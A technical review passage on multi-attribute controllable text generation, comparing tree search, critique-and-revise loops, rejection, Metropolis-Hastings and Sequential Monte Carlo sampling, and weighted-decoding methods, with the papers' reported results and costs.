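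Topic and speaker have little influence on the choice. Their similarity scores are all close to 0.8, which adds about 0.08 to almost any summary's score. Raising their average by 0.02 adds 0.002, the same as reducing the average numerical deviation from 5 to 4.95.

A smaller $\beta$ gives topic and speaker more weight but makes length control worse. With Llama-3.3-70B on meetings, lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 0.01 raised the topic score from 0.795 to 0.800 and the speaker score from 0.798 to 0.801. The average length deviation roughly doubled, from 7.63 to 15.77 words, which is about the same as with the plain prompt and no search.

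Ryu and colleagues also tried replacing the measured score with the model's own forecast. During the search, they asked the model whether further adjustments could satisfy all the targets and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This made almost no difference with the 70B model, but with a 1B model the length deviation rose from 17.96 to 21.98 words.

### How much does the order matter?

Ryu and colleagues ran two comparisons, each with as many generations as PACO has simulations, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of extra attempts. *Joint revision* prompts for all the attributes each time, while *random order* rewrites for one randomly chosen attribute at a time. Both return the best summary they find.

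Another experiment tested whether the model could plan the revisions itself. In *implicit self-planning*, a single prompt tells the model to think step by step about the order and then write the summary. In *explicit self-planning*, the model sees its first draft, lists the attributes to fix, and fixes them one rewrite at a time. An *adaptive* version also lets the model skip attributes or return to them.

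These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on the MACSum meetings. Lower is better for the three deviations, and higher is better for topic and speaker.

| Method | Extractiveness | Length | Specificity | Topic | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.43 | 15.72 | 7.11 | 0.800 | 0.798 |
| Implicit self-planning | 7.35 | 27.70 | 8.09 | 0.802 | 0.795 |
| Explicit self-planning | 7.44 | 28.19 | 7.32 | 0.808 | 0.794 |
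| Adaptive self-planning | 7.08 | 24.52 | 7.32 | 0.801 | 0.795 |
| Joint revision | 5.19 | 11.19 | 5.18 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| Random order | 5.44 | 11.16 | 4.24 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| PACO | 4.91 | 7.63 | 3.81 | 0.795 | 0.798 |

PACO has the smallest deviation on all three numerical attributes, and its length error is half that of the plain prompt. Revising jointly or in random order, without a plan, also gives more than half of that improvement. For extractiveness, joint revision achieves about four-fifths of PACO's gain. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making several attempts, measuring them and keeping the best.

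The search still helps, mainly with length, where PACO's average miss is 3.5 words smaller than with random order. Ryu and colleagues attribute this to structured planning. Some of the gain may instead come from PACO's ability to return to an earlier summary and try a different rewrite, which a single chain of revisions can't do, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Self-planning did worse than the plain prompt on every numerical attribute. In the explicit versions, the model starts from a draft written with the same kind of prompt as the plain baseline, so on average its revisions moved the summary further from the length target. These versions return the last summary even if an earlier one was better, while PACO and the other two methods can discard a bad rewrite, so the comparison is a poor test of planning alone. But the plans also looked weak, since even in the adaptive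 version the model produced much the same plan for most meetings, while PACO's sequences varied with the draft.

There seems to be no best order for fixing attributes. On DialogSum, a dataset of everyday conversations, the 70B model's early rewrites addressed a mix of attributes, and its later ones mostly corrected length, which other rewrites tend to change. The 1B model gained little from adjusting anything except length.

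On news articles, the 70B results followed the same pattern. The length deviation fell from 10.91 words with the plain prompt to 7.15 with joint revision, 6.62 with random order and 4.81 with PACO. The extractiveness deviation was only slightly lower with PACO than with joint revision, at 4.49 points against 4.58.

### Can a 1B model match a 70B model?

The abstract of the PACO paper says that PACO with Llama-3.2-1B rivals the control of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B baselines. The evidence for this differs between datasets:

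| Dataset and method | Extractiveness | Length | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings: 1B, plain prompt | 10.79 | 55.68 | 9.30 |
| Meetings: 1B, PACO | 9.30 | 17.96 | 7.22 |
| Meetings: 70B, plain prompt | 6.43 | 15.72 | 7.11 |
| News: 1B, plain prompt | 7.84 | 9.67 | 4.27 |
| News: 1B, PACO | 7.53 | 4.58 | 3.73 |
| News: 70B, plain prompt | 8.03 | 10.91 | 3.58 |
| DialogSum: 1B, plain prompt | 20.45 | 15.65 | 52.43 |
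| DialogSum: 1B, PACO | 14.17 | 6.28 | 28.48 |
| DialogSum: 70B, plain prompt | 14.91 | 2.26 | 20.82 |

For meetings, the claim nearly holds for length and specificity but fails for extractiveness, where PACO closes only about a third of the gap between the two models. On DialogSum, the small model with PACO matches the large one on extractiveness but misses the length target by almost three times as much.

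On news, the 1B model was already slightly ahead of the 70B model on both extractiveness and length with a plain prompt. It also beats the 70B model on both with PACO, but this doesn't show that PACO can close a gap between a smaller model and a larger one.

The comparison also gives the small model nine attempts and the large model one. This is reasonable for comparing results relative to computation, because nine runs of a 1B model take much less computation than one run of a 70B model, but it is weaker evidence about the value of model size. When the 70B model had several attempts and no tree search, it missed the length target for meetings by 11 words, compared with 18 for the 1B model with PACO.

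Matching the targets doesn't make the summaries equally good, either. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the human one. On meetings, the 1B summaries with PACO scored 0.288, compared with 0.328 for the plain 70B summaries.

### Choosing by the test score

PACO selects summaries with the same measures that Ryu and colleagues use to evaluate them. This is harmless for length, because word count is what the user asked to control. Extractiveness is similar if the user accepts its definition.

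The specificity score depends on the entity tagger, FLAIR. If FLAIR wrongly tags an ordinary word as a name in one of nine summaries, that summary may be selected because of the error. Chance differences in the topic and speaker scores could also affect the selection, though the small weight of these scores limits the effect. An independent check would evaluate the selected summaries with a different tagger or human judges.

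This most affects the comparison with the plain prompt and self-planning, which use no measurements. Joint revision and random order are fairer comparisons because they also select by the test measures. On ROUGE-1, which isn't used for selection, PACO and the plain prompt tied at 0.328 when the 70B model summarized meetings, so at least by that measure, control didn't make the summaries less like the human ones.

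The cost is considerable. With the 70B model, Ryu and colleagues report these average times per summary:

| Method | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22.8 |
| Implicit self-planning | 33.4 |
| Adaptive self-planning | 90.9 |
| Explicit self-planning | 104.3 |
| PACO | 196.4 |

PACO takes 8.6 times as long as the plain prompt, which fits with writing up to nine summaries. More hardware would not speed this up much, because each simulation depends on the scores of the earlier ones. A three-minute wait may be acceptable for a single important document, but it would be slow for a service that summarizes meetings on demand.

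### Who checks the draft?

Programs can measure the MACSum attributes, but ordinary requests also contain constraints such as "in a funny tone". Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) proposed an early general method in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, short for "decompose, critique and refine". A model splits the request into a list of constraints, a critic judges the draft against each one, and the model rewrites the draft using the critic's comments. The last two steps repeat until the critic finds no failures or the process reaches its limit, which was ten rounds in these experiments.

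Ferraz and colleagues tested it with Mistral 7B on IFEval and on 302 real user requests with 1,055 constraints. The baseline was a single prompt that told the model to make sure it followed all the constraints. The joint pass rates depended mostly on the critic:

| Source of the constraint list and critic | Real requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral for both | 75.2% | 60.1% |
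| Mistral's list, fine-tuned critic | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Correct list, fine-tuned critic | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Correct list, ideal critic | 93.7% | 80.4% |

Revising drafts based on Mistral's own criticism didn't help, and it made responses to real requests slightly worse. A poor critic misses real errors and flags correct text for changes. The fine-tuned critic did better, but it is an additional model that had to be trained.

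The result with the ideal critic is an upper bound, because that critic is essentially the judge that also grades the final answers. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo for real requests and the benchmark's own checking program for IFEval. Still, the result shows that Mistral can fix many of its errors when given an accurate description of them. The revisions sometimes made the writing worse. Even with the ideal critic, another model rated the original IFEval answer better in 30.6% of cases and the revised one better in 20.4%.

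A year later, *Divide-Verify-Refine* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the critic with tools. The model splits the request into constraints and picks a tool to check each one, such as a word counter or a topic classifier. If the answer fails a constraint, the tool returns a description of the error and the change needed, for example that the answer has two bullet points and needs two more. The model then fixes one failed constraint at a time. The system stores successful repairs as it works and gives the model earlier ones of the same type as examples.

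Their experiments show how much the content of the feedback matters. For requests with six constraints, Llama-3.1-8B achieved these joint pass rates with up to five attempts:

| Feedback to the model | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 25.3% |
| The model's own critique | 25.7% |
| Whether the whole answer passes | 37.2% |
| Which constraints fail | 43.2% |
| What is wrong and how to fix it, with examples | 49.6% |

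Sampling new answers and using the tools to pick among them reached 36.3%, so telling the model only that it had failed was hardly better than starting again. Self-critique was almost useless, perhaps because models struggle to tell whether an answer meets a constraint. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, three small models judged this correctly only 53% to 57% of the time, close to guessing.

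Choosing a tool was easier than judging the text. About 95% of the tools Llama-3.1-8B chose were correct, and it found 88% of those it needed. But it chose exactly the right set for only 62% of requests, so in many cases a constraint went unchecked or the model received feedback about one that didn't exist. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones may judge their own work better. For counting tasks, a program will still use less compute and be more reliable.

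The requests in this test had few built-in conflicts, because Zhang and colleagues treated the constraints as independent and removed hidden length requirements. Repairing constraints separately is harder when they conflict. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DeCRIM with GPT-4o on three benchmarks. They allowed up to six rounds per answer, and it used about four. On ComplexBench, the hardest of the three, DeCRIM raised the per-constraint pass rate from 66.7% to 75.1%. But it balanced only 54.2% of directly opposed constraints, up from 28.5% with a plain prompt. Fixing one constraint of a pair often broke the other, and the process alternated between them until it ran out of rounds.

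Their alternative deals with conflicts before the model writes. It samples 11 answers to estimate how meeting one constraint changes the chance of meeting another. When two constraints interfere, a model writes a *bridge constraint*, an extra instruction that shows how to satisfy both. If an answer must be comprehensive but under 200 words, the bridge might tell the model to use structured sections with bullet points. If a summary has high targets for extractiveness and specificity, the bridge could tell it to copy phrases that contain names, since each copied name counts toward both.

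With these bridges, GPT-4o balanced 73.9% of the opposed constraints on ComplexBench and needed 1.28 rounds on average, not counting the 11 sampled answers. Zhao and colleagues report that the first round uses 37% more tokens on requests with many conflicts. That figure is hard to reconcile with writing 11 full answers for each request, so the saving in computation is less clear than the gain in balancing constraints.

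## How far does sampling many outputs and selecting among them go?

When a model revises a draft to fix one attribute, it often disturbs another. Sampling avoids this problem because the model writes many separate summaries instead of revising a draft, and a program keeps one that meets every constraint.

### Rejection sampling

The ideal is to draw texts from the base model's own distribution, restricted to those that satisfy all the constraints. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, write this target as

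$$g(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,\Phi(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for the whole text $x$. For yes-or-no constraints, $\Phi(x)$ is 1 if the text meets all of them and 0 otherwise. $Z$ is the total probability of the texts that pass. Passing texts keep their relative probabilities, so if one passing summary is twice as likely as another under the base model, it stays twice as likely.

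*Rejection sampling* draws from this distribution exactly. The model writes a text, and a program discards it unless it meets every constraint. The method needs only the model's output. Its drawback is speed, because each accepted text takes $1/Z$ draws on average.

Suppose each of $k$ constraints holds with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Then $Z=0.6^k$, and a 95% chance of at least one full success takes $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-0.6^k)$ draws, rounded up:

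| Constraints | Chance that one draw passes | Average draws to a success | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 4.6 | 13 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 12.9 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 165 | 494 |

A better prompt greatly reduces the number of draws needed. If it raises the probability of meeting each constraint from 0.6 to 0.8, the 38 draws fall to 8 and the 494 fall to 27. Conflicting constraints require more draws, because the probability that a text meets both is lower than the product of the two separate probabilities.

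### Keeping the best of N

Rejection sampling can run for a long time without returning anything. *Best-of-N* sets the number of draws in advance and returns the output with the highest score, even if that output misses a target. PACO's tree search also ends by picking the best of up to nine summaries.

Selection also depends on the scorer's accuracy. A word counter makes no mistakes, but a classifier for tone or topic does, and its mistakes matter more as constraints accumulate. If a scorer accepts every good draft and 2% of the bad ones, then with the probabilities above, 81% of the drafts it accepts at five constraints meet them all. At ten constraints only 23% do, because good drafts are rarer than the bad ones it accepts. Drawing more samples doesn't change that share.

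The table also assumes that the draws are independent, which is optimistic because outputs from the same model and prompt tend to share the same failures. In one experiment, however, the draws did about as well as independent ones would. *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write a first answer and then up to 15 more, and kept the one closest to the length requirement. For news summaries with an exact target length, the first answer was right 15.7% of the time. Selection raised this to 93.8%, compared with the 93.5% expected from 16 independent draws.

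The same calculation fails for general instructions with an upper limit on length. The first answer met the limit 37.2% of the time, so at least one of 16 independent draws should almost always meet it, but 22.7% of the requests still had no acceptable answer. This is probably because the 37.2% is an average over easy requests and others for which GPT-4 nearly always wrote too much.

This effect can be large. In the five-constraint case, 7.8% of drafts pass, so 38 draws would succeed for 95% of requests if every request had the same chance. If half the requests instead have a 15% chance per draft and the other half about 0.55%, the average is the same, but 38 draws succeed for only 59% of requests. Resampling fell short in a similar way in the *Divide-Verify-Refine* experiments with six constraints. Five independent draws would have given a joint pass rate of about 77%, more than twice what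 Llama-3.1-8B achieved, although errors in choosing the checking tools explain part of the gap.

A verifier can only choose an answer that the model has already produced, so a better verifier can't solve this problem. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of best-of-N for questions about videos, tested whether letting the model zoom, crop and retrieve frames would produce more correct candidates. On 500 questions, these tools did not change the accuracy that a perfect verifier would achieve.

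### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

Best-of-N starts again with each draft and learns nothing from a near miss. *Metropolis-Hastings sampling* moves from one text to the next instead. It proposes a change to the current text $y$, which gives a new text $y'$, and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{f(y')\,p(y')\,q(y\mid y')}{f(y)\,p(y)\,q(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

The function $f$ scores how well a text meets the constraints, and $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. Because the formula uses only ratios, the unknown $Z$ cancels out. The rule always accepts a proposal when the ratio is at least 1 and sometimes accepts a worse one, so the process can leave a dead end. With enough steps, the texts it visits follow the target distribution.

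Gu and colleagues set $f$ to one divided by the distance from the target length. Suppose the target is 60 words and the program proposes replacing a 66-word summary with a 63-word one. The distance falls from 6 to 3, so $f$ doubles. If the two summaries are equally good and each is equally likely to be proposed from the other, the ratio is 2 and the program accepts the change. It would accept the reverse change half the time.

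Their method works with models that return only text and don't provide $p(y)$. It replaces the ratio of probabilities with the model's comparison of the two answers' quality. They also assume that proposals are equally likely in both directions. In the full version, the proposal prompt states the current word count and how many words to add or delete. The acceptance rule in that version uses an upper bound instead of the exact probability. The method therefore follows the form of Metropolis-Hastings sampling but doesn't sample exactly from the target.

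An ablation with Llama-3.1-8B on news summaries separates the parts. Each version except the first had five further attempts:

| Method | Exact length | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.7% | 3.88 words |
| New drafts, keeping the best | 38.8% | 1.18 words |
| Metropolis-Hastings, no word count in the prompt | 40.2% | 1.47 words |
| Metropolis-Hastings with the word count | 93.3% | 0.14 words |

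The acceptance rule alone was hardly better than drawing new drafts. Nearly all the gain came from telling the model how many words to add or delete, the kind of feedback that also made revision work. ROUGE scores barely changed, so the corrections didn't seem to make the summaries less like the human ones. With 16 chains in parallel, the model produced the exact length every time.

Gu and colleagues controlled only length. The formula extends easily to five attributes by making $f$ a product of five scores, but the proposals are harder to extend, because revisions again interfere with each other when a prompt asks for ten fewer words, two more names and more copying.

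Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) tested two objectives at once in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, using complete new drafts as proposals. They fine-tuned one version of a small Gemma model for accuracy and another for brevity, then combined the two versions' next-token probabilities. The method therefore needs a model trained for each objective and access to its probabilities. Combining the probabilities one token at a time ignores how much they will differ later in the text. The acceptance rule corrects for this by favouring drafts on which they differed less.

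On grade-school mathematics problems, using 17 drafts per question raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points over the uncorrected combination and shortened answers by 16 to 42 tokens. Three drafts gave most of the accuracy gain. When the attributes were helpfulness and harmlessness, the correction raised harmlessness scores but lowered helpfulness scores.

Kurennoy and colleagues also proved that, in some cases, the number of drafts needed grows exponentially with their length, whatever rule is used to choose among the finished drafts. In their example, the combined model takes one of two branches 62.5% of the time when the correct share is 50%. This small error compounds if a text repeats the choice independently many times. By their formula, a text with 100 such choices needs on the order of 25 drafts, one with 200 needs about 640, and one with 300 needs about 16,000.

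### One penalty per attribute

*Energy-based sampling* gives each attribute a penalty and adds the penalties up:

$$E(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i E_i(x),\qquad p(x)\propto e^{-E(x)}$$

The total $E$ is the *energy* of the text, and texts with lower energy are more probable. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much each penalty counts. Reducing a penalty by one unit makes a text 2.7 times as probable if the penalty's weight is 1, and 20 times as probable if it is 3. When two attributes conflict, the weights determine which one is favored.

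Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, sampled from such a distribution by changing one word at a time. The program hides a random word, BERT proposes a replacement, and a Metropolis-Hastings step accepts or rejects it. The scorers can be any programs or models that return a number, so the method needs no access to their internals. In one task, it rewrote sentences to change how much control a character has, for example by replacing "wish" with "pursue". A classifier and a list of verbs offered two ways to measure this:

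| Penalty for the attribute | Success by the classifier | Success by the verb list | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 96.5% | 69.0% | 1.4 |
| Verb list only | 23.1% | 86.0% | 1.6 |
| Both | 90.2% | 89.4% | 2.5 |

Each measure improved most clearly when the energy included it. Including both gave good results on both but changed more of the original sentence. When the method changed the sentiment of reviews, a higher weight on the sentiment classifier gave 90.0% success, measured by an outside classifier, with 2.8 words changed per sentence. A higher weight on staying close to the original gave 82.9% success with 1.8 words changed.

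The method can also produce text that scores well but lacks the intended attribute. When it generated 12-token texts with a specified sentiment, its own classifier classified 94.3% of them as correct, but an outside classifier classified only 65.1% as correct. Best-of-N has the same risk whenever a trained classifier scores the outputs.

A program that edits one word at a time is slow to reach very different text. To get from a summary about the budget to one about staffing, it has to pass through sentences that are half about each, and it will reject most of them. Statisticians call this *slow mixing*. In *COLD Decoding*, Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) saw this when they used Mix and Match to rewrite story endings for a changed beginning. The rewritten endings stayed close to the originals but fitted the new beginning poorly.

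COLD changes all the words at once. It represents each position in the text by a score for every token in the vocabulary, so that the text can change by small amounts. It then repeats the update

$$\tilde y^{(n+1)}=\tilde y^{(n)}-\eta\,\nabla E(\tilde y^{(n)})+\epsilon^{(n)}$$

where $\tilde y$ stands for all these scores and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla E$ gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the energy. The random noise $\epsilon$ keeps the process from always ending at the same text. After 2,000 steps, the program turns the scores back into words. This needs the model's weights and penalties with usable gradients. A word counter or a program that tags names has none, so these attributes would need smooth approximations.

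Qin and colleagues chose the weights for each task using development data. Adding penalties made the output worse in some ways. In one experiment, COLD wrote a sentence to link the beginning and end of a story. With all the penalties, human raters scored its output 4.17 out of 5 for grammar and 2.83 for overall coherence. Without the penalty for missing keywords, grammar rose to 4.54 and coherence fell to 2.69.

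*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) proposes MuCoLa, a method that replaces fixed weights with thresholds, such as a toxicity score below 0.01, so users don't have to balance scores on different scales by hand. While a text violates a threshold, the program keeps raising that constraint's weight. Once the text complies, the weight falls back towards zero, leaving only the base model's probability to guide the text. Kumar and colleagues required 20-token texts to satisfy two sentiment classifiers trained on different kinds of reviews. A third classifier judged 96% of the results positive, compared with 88% and 83% with either classifier alone.

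Thresholds can't reconcile conflicting constraints. When Kumar and colleagues asked for positive texts that contained a word typical of negative ones, or the reverse, MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time. It is also 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary generation, and it tended to repeat itself at the end of 50-token texts. Like Mix and Match and COLD, it needs a length set in advance, which for a summary fixes the number of tokens but not the number of words.

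All three methods date from the period of GPT-2 and BERT. A recent successor, *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026), applies the same idea, multiplying one distribution per constraint, to LLaDA, a diffusion language model. The model writes stories that must, for example, include a hungry cat and have an air of mystery. The paper measures adherence by the probability that another model, Qwen2.5, assigns to the story, which only indirectly tests whether the cat appears.

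### Sequential Monte Carlo

All the methods so far work on whole texts, even when the opening already makes success impossible. If a summary of at most 60 words must take 90% of them from the source, it fails at the seventh word that isn't from the source, and writing the rest wastes computation. *Sequential Monte Carlo* checks texts as the model writes them and shifts computation to the promising ones. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a way to steer large language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They said it takes about as much computation as beam search, which also extends several partial texts at once.

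The partial texts are called *particles*, and each has a weight. The method repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** The model adds a token to every unfinished particle.
2. **Reweight.** A program scores the longer texts and updates their weights. If the tokens come from the base model's own distribution, the rule is $w_t=w_{t-1}\,\Phi(x_{\le t})/\Phi(x_{<t})$, so a weight rises when the new token improves the score.
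3. **Resample.** The program draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. Strong particles get several copies, and weak ones disappear.

Suppose four partial summaries contain 1, 2, 5 and 7 words that aren't in the source, and the program gives them weights of 4, 3, 1 and 0. On average, resampling makes two copies of the first, 1.5 of the second, 0.5 of the third and none of the fourth. The copies soon differ, because the model samples the next words separately for each. Loula and colleagues resample only when a few partial texts hold most of the weight, since frequent copying leaves too many texts with the same opening.

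The method has to interrupt the model, then copy and continue unfinished texts. It also needs next-token probabilities if the program excludes some tokens in advance, as in Loula and colleagues' experiments. They combined a grammar with a second check that takes more computation, such as whether each column in a database query belongs to the right table. With ten particles, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 62.0% on database queries and from 6.3% to 41.9% on formal descriptions of a planning goal. In three of four domains, the method did at least as well as a version without resampling that used ten times as many particles.

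Code suits this approach because a program can often detect that an unfinished line is already wrong. Summaries are harder to judge before they are finished. New words can be counted at any point, but the first 30 words don't show whether the summary will end at 60, and a summary that names nobody in its first sentence may name five people in the second. If the program scores such openings too harshly, it deletes texts that would have succeeded. Some earlier methods trained extra networks to predict the final score from partial text, while *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses a reward to guide the particles without training.

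McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, handle the problem with two checks. A quick check looks for clues, such as the word "enjoy", while the model is writing, and a stricter one parses the text at the end to confirm the construction, such as "enjoy swimming". GPT-5.4 wrote most of these checks as short programs, but the researchers had to revise eight by hand for the 29 constructions in their main test.

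That test gives the best evidence on several constraints in ordinary prose. Llama-3.1-8B had to continue a conversation using one to six grammatical constructions, and another model judged whether they were present:

| Particles | 1 construction | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 52.0% | 44.8% | 38.2% |
| 4 | 79.8% | 74.0% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| 8 | 82.5% | 77.8% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 86.6% | 86.3% | 75.0% | 68.2% |

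With six constructions, eight particles gave most of the improvement, and increasing the number to 32 added only 1.5 points. The figures appear to be per-constraint rates. If so, and if the constructions appear independently of one another, only about 10% of replies would contain all six, even with 32 particles. More particles lowered the ratings for appropriateness and relevance by less than 0.2 points.

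In a separate test by McCurdy and colleagues, Qwen2-0.5B produced a single target construction 95% of the time with four particles. When they also limited it to about 3,400 word forms that learners would know, the rate fell to 85%. Using eight particles raised it to 94%.

Speed is another limit. With 32 particles, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 60 words per minute, slower than the 70 to 90 words per minute that language learners can read. A stronger model may also make the search unnecessary. Across 1,218 constructions tested one at a time, GPT-5.4 with a single prompt succeeded at least 93% of the time at every difficulty level, while Llama-3.1-8B with 16 particles, guided by checks that GPT-5.4 had written, succeeded 72% to 89% of the time.

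## How can next-token probabilities be shifted toward several attributes?

Sampling methods generate a lot of text that they later discard. *Weighted decoding* generates a single text instead. Before the model picks each token, a program raises the probabilities of tokens that suit the requested attributes.

### From Bayes' rule to a product of scores

Suppose a user wants a text with attribute $a$. The text so far is $x_{<t}$, and $x_t$ is a candidate for the next token. Bayes' rule gives

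$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,P(a\mid x_{\le t})}{P(a\mid x_{<t})}$$

The first factor is the base model's next-token probability. The second, $P(a\mid x_{\le t})$, is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if the model adds the candidate token. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a program can drop it and rescale the products to add up to one.

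With several attributes, the second factor becomes the probability that the text will have all of them. Training a scorer for every combination is impractical, so methods usually assume that the attributes are independent given the text so far and multiply their separate scores:

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a_1,\dots,a_k)\propto P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\prod_{j=1}^{k}P(a_j\mid x_{\le t})^{\lambda_j}$$

The exponent $\lambda_j$ is the control strength. A value of 1 follows Bayes' rule, 0 removes the attribute's effect, and larger values strengthen it. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) starts from this formula with the same strength for all attributes.

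Imagine a summary that begins "The meeting covered" and should be about the budget and sound formal. With three candidate words and both strengths at 1, the calculation is:

| Next word | Base probability | Budget score | Formality score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plans | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.22 |
| spending | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.26 |
| expenditure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.51 |

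"Expenditure" goes from the least probable word to the most probable, because it scores reasonably well on both attributes. Raising both strengths to 2 would increase its probability to 0.80.

The independence assumption leads to double counting when attributes overlap. Suppose the user asks for "budget" and "public finances" instead, and the two scorers give identical scores. The second request adds nothing, so the budget score should count once, which gives the three words probabilities of 0.26, 0.47 and 0.26. Multiplying both scores counts it twice and gives 0.11, 0.61 and 0.28. This in effect doubles the control strength for the budget, though the user didn't ask for that.

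If the scores were exact and the attributes were independent, decoding with a strength of 1 would sample from the same distribution as rejection sampling, without discarding any samples. Real scorers are approximate, and much of the work on weighted decoding concerns where the scores should come from.

### PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts

PPLM (Dathathri et al., 2019) changes the probabilities indirectly, by adjusting the model's activations. It is slow because finding the adjustment requires a backward pass through the model at every token, in addition to the usual forward pass.

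*GeDi* (2020) scores tokens with a second language model, which can write text with or without the attribute, depending on a label. If a token is much more probable under the label "positive" than under "negative", Bayes' rule gives it a high score for positivity. The second model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once, so the program doesn't have to score candidates one by one. Its training also rewards correct classification, because models trained only to generate text tend to be worse classifiers.

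FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a classifier that judges unfinished text. According to Shin and colleagues, the classifier learns from every prefix of each training text, with each prefix given the label of the whole text. Because the classifier has to score each candidate token separately, FUDGE considers only the most probable ones.

*DExperts* (2021) adds two fine-tuned language models, an expert that writes text with the attribute and an anti-expert that writes text without it. For a single attribute, the rule is

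$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{anti}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Generation takes two to three times as long as with the base model alone, depending on the size of the helper models. With helper models of the same size, both DExperts and GeDi were about 100 times faster than PPLM.

These designs become awkward with many attributes. Shin and colleagues point out that GeDi and DExperts need a separate language model for each attribute value, and all of them have to be in memory during generation.

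### Model arithmetic

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, avoid most of this training. They run one model with several prompts, such as one that asks for formal text and one that asks for cheerful text, and combine the resulting distributions:

$$\log P(x)=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\log Q_i(x)}{\sum_i\lambda_i}+\text{constant}$$

Each $Q_i$ is the next-token distribution under one prompt. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the formula is again a weighted product. A negative weight steers the text away from an attribute. For instance, $2M_{\text{formal}}-M$ exaggerates the difference between the formal prompt and a neutral one, which makes the text more formal than the formal prompt alone does. Classifiers fit the same notation, and FUDGE becomes $M+C$, where $C$ is the classifier.

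A product can hardly raise a token to which one of the distributions assigns almost no probability. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore add a *union* operator, which takes the larger of two probabilities for each token. Union also makes subtraction more precise. The formula $M-0.96\,\text{union}(M_{\text{toxic}},M)$ lowers only the tokens that are more probable under a toxic prompt and leaves the others in their original proportions.

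One test used replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the website 4chan. With Llama-2-13b, the average toxicity score fell from 0.288 without control to 0.234 with FUDGE and 0.201 with the union formula. Adding a toxicity classifier to the formula reduced it to 0.172. GPT-4 preferred these replies to those from PREADD, the best earlier method, in 43% of cases and preferred PREADD's in 35%.

They also mixed three attributes at a time. One formula controlled happiness, simplicity and sports content, and another controlled formality, educational content and simplicity. On 1,000 tasks, each attribute became stronger as its weight increased, in most cases almost linearly. Perplexity reached at most 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst single prompt. Because they changed one weight at a time and measured how strongly that attribute appeared, the results show that each control still works in a mixture,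 but they don't show that one text can hit a target for all three.

Every prompt in the formula needs its own run of the model at every token. Four runs took 97 milliseconds per token, compared with 25 for one. With *speculative sampling*, part of the formula proposes several tokens, and the parts that need more compute then check them all in a single run. This reduced the four runs per token to an average of 1.32 to 1.44, and the time to between 43 and 46 milliseconds, without changing the distribution of the output. The method doesn't work for classifiers, which still have to run at every token.

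### Palette and the problem of overlap

A prompt can carry attributes that nobody asked for. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a formal reply in a child's tone. A child's tone implies informality, so adding the distributions for the two attributes weakens the formality.

They treat overlap as *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much one attribute's next token reveals about the other's once the combined output is known. It is zero when there is no overlap. Minimizing it leads to a coefficient that changes from token to token. Leaving out some scaling and a minor term, the rule is

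$$\log P(x)\propto\log p_b(x)+\sum_i s_i\,c_i(x)\log p_i(x),\qquad c_i(x)=1+\frac{1}{p_i(x)}$$

where $p_b$ is the base model's distribution, $p_i$ is the distribution under the prompt for attribute $i$, and $s_i$ is the strength the user sets. Tokens that the attribute prompt makes improbable get a larger coefficient, which pushes them down further.

The coefficient grows without limit as $p_i$ approaches zero, so in the experiments Yang and colleagues replaced $p_i$ in the fraction with its sigmoid, which lies between 0.5 and 0.73. This limits $c_i$ to values between about 3 and 2.37, making it not much more flexible than a constant. It also depends only on the attribute's own distribution. The final rule doesn't measure how much two attributes have in common, so two identical prompts would still count twice.

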